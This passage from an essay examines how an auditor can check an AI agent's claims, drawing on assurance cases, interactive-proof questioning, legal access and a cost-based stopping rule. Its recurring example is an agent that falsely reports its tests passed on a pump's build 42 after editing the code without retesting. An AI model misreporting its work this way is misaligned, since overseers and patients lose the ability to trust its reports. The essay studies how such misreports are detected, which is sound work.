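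Whether a coherentist auditor catches the problem depends on what she compares. The agent may report that the tests passed in its summary, its message to the hospital and its answers to her questions, because it draws on the same earlier result each time. If she asks a second agent to review the summary, it will probably agree. To find the contradiction, she has to compare these reports with evidence from a different source, such as the server's record that the last edit came fifteen minutes after the last test.

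More evidence of the same kind won't help her much either. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, show why with a formula. If C is a claim and E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence, then

P(C | E₁, E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

New evidence raises the probability of a claim most when it is unlikely given the old evidence alone, but likely if the claim is also true. Suppose that tests of build 42 have made the auditor 90 per cent sure that it respects the maximum dose. The same tests will almost certainly pass again whether or not she is right, so rerunning them adds almost nothing. Now suppose that she has a program that analyses code without running it, and that build 42 would pass this analysis with probability 0.95 if it respects the maximum dose and 0.2 if it doesn't. Before she runs the analysis, the probability of a pass is 0.9 ×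 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. If the build passes, her confidence rises to 0.855/0.875, or about 98 per cent.

With the infinitist audit, everything depends on checking whether the reasons are true. Suppose the agent gives four:

- The test program reported 240 passes. This is relevant, new and true.
- The test program runs the complete safety suite. This is also relevant, new and true.
- The suite finished without a failure. This is true but repeats the report of 240 passes.
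- The tests ran on the program that I delivered. This is relevant and new, but false.

The questioning brought out the assumption that matters. But if the auditor scored the reasons only for relevance and novelty, the false one would get full marks. She has to compare the checksums, as the foundationalist did, to find out that it is false.

A reliabilist auditor might look at 200 earlier reports in which the agent said that its software had passed. She reruns the tests on the delivered programs and finds that 190 of the reports (95 per cent) were true. But in 20 of the 200 cases the agent had edited the program after its last test, and only 11 of those reports (55 per cent) were true. The current report belongs to that group, so the lower figure is the better guide, but she can know this only if she knows about the late edit.

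Lotz and Wenzel explain why such records work better for other equipment. A laboratory validates an analyser against reference standards and doesn't recheck it with every use. It is sensible to stop checking there because the analyser always does the same job, whereas an agent gets a different task each time.

The auditor's obvious next step is to run the 240 tests on build 42. If they all pass, the agent's report was true, although the agent had no good grounds for part of it. If any fail, the report was false. Either way, the auditor won't know that the pump is safe, because 240 tests can't cover everything it might do.

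### Where an assurance case stops

Engineers who build pumps and aircraft have to defend much larger claims than those in a test report. They often use an assurance case, a structured argument that starts from a claim such as "this pump is safe to use in this hospital", divides it into smaller claims, and supports the smallest ones with evidence. For the pump, one of the smallest claims might be that the software never exceeds the prescribed dose, and the evidence for it would be the test log.

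Bloomfield and Rushby, whose strict version is called Assurance 2.0, let a branch end in evidence or in an assumption. They recommend that the lowest claim describe only what somebody measured, such as that build 42 passed 240 tests. The engineers then argue separately that this measurement shows something useful, such as that the software respects the dose limit. This makes them defend the link that caused trouble with the palm lines. The results should also come in one package with the version of the software, the requirements and the test equipment, sealed with a checksum. An auditor would then notice immediately that the agent's log belonged to build 41.

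The argument for the second step may be long and technical, so Bloomfield and Rushby keep it in a separate document that specialists maintain and review. In an example they borrow from C. Michael Holloway, a teenager called Jon wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game, and Jon's father asks for an assurance case that Tim is a safe driver. Including all the research on young men's driving would overwhelm the case, so Bloomfield and Rushby would cite the research and argue only that it is credible and applies to Tim. Someone who doubts the research can question the specialists.

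Bloomfield and Rushby's "stopping criterion" is that the whole case should be indefeasible, meaning that the engineers have considered objections so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. This demanding standard ends the regress in the engineers' judgement about which doubts are credible. People building a case that a system is safe tend to read the evidence in its favour. To make the judgement harder to fudge, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for the approach, recommends a documented search for objections, including a countercase that argues for the opposite of the main claim.

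An objection in an assurance case is called a defeater. Suppose the auditor is assessing build 42 and attaches a defeater to the test log: "this log describes build 41". According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies these methods to advanced AI, the affected claim then counts as unsupported, as does every claim above it, up to the claim that the system is safe. None of them counts as false, since build 42 may be safe even though nobody has yet given a good reason to think so.

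The agent might reply with its own defeater, claiming that the late edit changed only a comment. The auditor can compare the two builds and see that the edit changed the rounding function, so her objection stands and somebody has to rerun the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby would keep a record of the whole dispute so that the next reviewer with the same doubt can see how it ended.

Some engineers count these disputes. If a case has ten defeaters and the team has resolved nine, these engineers write its score as 9|10. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that confidence is supposed to rise as the team resolves doubts, but nothing defines by how much. A score of 9|10 doesn't mean 90 per cent confidence, since the remaining doubt could be that all the tests were run on the wrong build.

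Some doubts will always remain, so Bloomfield and Rushby sort them by risk, which is the likelihood of a failure multiplied by its severity. A significant doubt is above the threshold for concern on its own, and the team must deal with it. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together could exceed it, so a team might accept ten but not a hundred. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even in large numbers. The team records the doubts it accepts so that a later reader can disagree.

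The regress can also return through the evidence. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish the safety argument, which explains how the design controls each hazard, from the confidence argument, which gives reasons to believe the safety argument. They want a confidence argument for every inference, piece of background information and item of evidence. For the test log, it would cover whether the tests were suitable and whether the testers followed the procedure. But a confidence argument has its own inferences and evidence, and a questioner could demand confidence arguments for those too. If every argument had five points that needed support, the safety argument would need five confidence arguments, which would need 25 more, which would need another 125.

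Hawkins and colleagues avoid this by letting the supporting part of a confidence argument stop when "no reasonable observer would deny" that the document it cites is positive evidence. This resembles Michael Williams's idea of default justification and has the same weakness. A reasonable observer might well have accepted the agent's log before anyone compared the checksums.

The hospital may be able to make a good assurance case for the pump's build 42 but not for the agent that wrote it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a case can only set out reasons that already exist in a system's design, and that for machine learning it may be impossible to find such reasons afterwards.

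### Questioning as an interactive proof

An assurance case takes a team months, so a user who wants to question a model for twenty minutes needs a different method. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes one based on interactive proofs from theoretical computer science, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier can't produce the argument herself, but she can ask questions that are likely to expose a false claim. In the paper's method, a language model is the prover and a person is the verifier.

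Their example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every condition that must hold for the claim to be true, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, and draws items from the list at random. If she draws the item about a speaker called Lee, the model must show her the entries for Lee's sessions. If Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the sessions overlap and the claim fails, however well the model argues.

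The method comes with a mathematical guarantee if it meets these conditions:

- The claim is definitely true or false, and it stays fixed, along with any records it refers to. If either changes, a new review begins.
- For each check that counts as evidence, there is a known limit q on the chance that a false claim passes, whatever the model says.
- The person carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability c.
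- She decides in advance how much evidence she needs and how many rounds she can manage. One failed check means rejection, and so does running out of rounds.

A false claim can pass a check because the check missed the fault or because the person made a mistake. The chance of passing is therefore at most

r = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, each pass multiplies it by 1/r, and the person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that she accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to her questions.

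The auditor may need many checks. Suppose the schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser wants at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a bad one. In the worst case only one requirement fails, so q is 0.99. If she carries out 90 per cent of checks correctly, r is 0.991 and she needs 332 passes. Going through the whole list twice would be better, because it takes only 200 checks and she would overlook a conflict both times with probability at most 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But at that error rate she might easily reject a good schedule by either method, so she should probably have a program compare the times.

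Random checks are more useful when each one is likely to expose an error. To verify a model's multiplication of two large matrices, a person could redo it or run five quick random tests, each of which a wrong answer passes at most half the time. If people make errors at the rates Zhang and colleagues assume, redoing the multiplication could miss a wrong answer up to 6.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent for the five tests. The assumed rates are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured how well people carry out such checks.

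In simulations, one model questioned another, but without the fixed checks that the guarantee requires. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Haiku accepted an answer that Sonnet had never changed, the answer was right 93.5 per cent of the time, compared with 51.1 per cent in the other cases. On a harder exam, Haiku accepted 32.1 per cent of the wrong first answers unchanged and only 25.0 per cent of the right ones. A questioner who doesn't understand the subject may be unable to tell a good reply from a bad one.

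Asking "why?" again does not meet these conditions. Zhang and colleagues let the person ask for clarification but don't count the clarification as evidence, because a model could explain a false claim just as clearly as a true one. The bleach warning is true or false, so it meets the first condition, but a further reason from the assistant has no known chance of exposing a mistake. The claim that build 42 passes its 240 tests fits the method well, although rerunning all the tests is simpler than sampling them. The method does not cover the claim that build 42 will never give an overdose, because Zhang and colleagues exclude claims about how a program behaves on every possible input.

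### What the law lets an auditor see

An auditor can question an assistant without anyone's permission, but she can't read its training data or a company's test logs. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of the models' training content, covering things like the main data collections and the most heavily used websites. She might learn from it that the training text included a large medical site, but the summary doesn't list every document.

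The European Commission can find out more because, since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, including by demanding documents, evaluating the models and imposing fines. An independent auditor benefits from these powers only if the Commission appoints her to help or publishes what it learns.

Illinois will require independent audits of certain AI developers from 2028. An audit of a company's safety procedures can establish whether the company followed them, and questions about that could properly stop at the auditor's report. The audit would not establish that a particular answer about chemicals is true, or that an agent tested the right build. For the pump, the hospital would do better to insist on a contract that gives it access to the test server.

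### A stopping rule

An auditor with unlimited access would still have to stop somewhere. One way to decide is to ask whether the next check is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the claim is false, d the probability that the check would reveal this, L the harm if people rely on the false claim, and k the cost of the check. The check is worth making if

p × d × L > k.

Suppose build 42 has a 5 per cent chance of failing a safety test, rerunning the tests would certainly reveal the failure, and the harm from that failure would come to £500,000. Rerunning them is then worth up to £25,000, and it might cost £20.

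How much checking the bleach warning needs depends on what the user plans to do. If he obeys the warning and it is false, he has needlessly cleaned his bath in two steps. That does him little harm, so he can stop checking almost at once. If the assistant had told him that the mixture was harmless, a mistake could put him in hospital. The reassurance therefore needs much more checking than the warning, although both concern the same chemistry.

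Nobody knows these numbers exactly, and asking how the auditor knows that p is 5 per cent would restart the regress. But she usually needs only a rough estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about accepted doubts, where it is enough to know that the risk is well below the threshold. A single cheap check can also look worthless when several together would be valuable, so the formula is better for choosing a general level of scrutiny than for deciding about every question. The auditor could turn it into a rule like this one, which she writes before she begins:

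1. State the exact claim, the version of anything it refers to, and who will rely on it.
2. If a mistake would cause only inconvenience, stop at a source that was in a position to know, after reading it.
3. If a mistake could injure someone, stop only at a record that the system making the claim did not produce. Confirm that the record applies to the current version, and make one further check that would probably fail in a different way.
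4. If a mistake could kill someone, also have an independent person repeat the checks, and resolve every recorded doubt or have a named person accept it in writing.
5. If time or money runs out first, report that the claim is unsupported.
6. Start again if the claim, the version or a source changes, or if somebody produces a specific reason for doubt.

Under this rule, a user who wants to follow the bleach warning can stop checking at the poison centre's page. The hospital has to rerun the tests on build 42, analyse its code, have someone else repeat both, and deal with the test that checks only the alarm.

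One could object that any such rule is arbitrary, since it could just as well require three kinds of check for an injury as two. Klein could compare the auditor to his Wednesday foundationalist.

The auditor has a reason for stopping where she does, because she chose the levels according to how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it is to prevent. She can't show that two checks are exactly right, just as a government can't show that a speed limit should be 30 miles an hour and not 31. The exact limit is partly arbitrary, but there are still good reasons to set one near 30. Writing the rule in advance also stops her from ending the audit as soon as she gets the answer she wants, and publishing it lets other people argue for a stricter one.

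A sceptic could question those reasons too, and the auditor would eventually run out of answers. She can use the rule to decide when to stop asking, but it can't put the claim beyond doubt. A Pyrrhonist could suspend judgement about the pump. So could the hospital, but it would still have to decide whether to connect the pump to a patient, and withholding the drug may also be dangerous.
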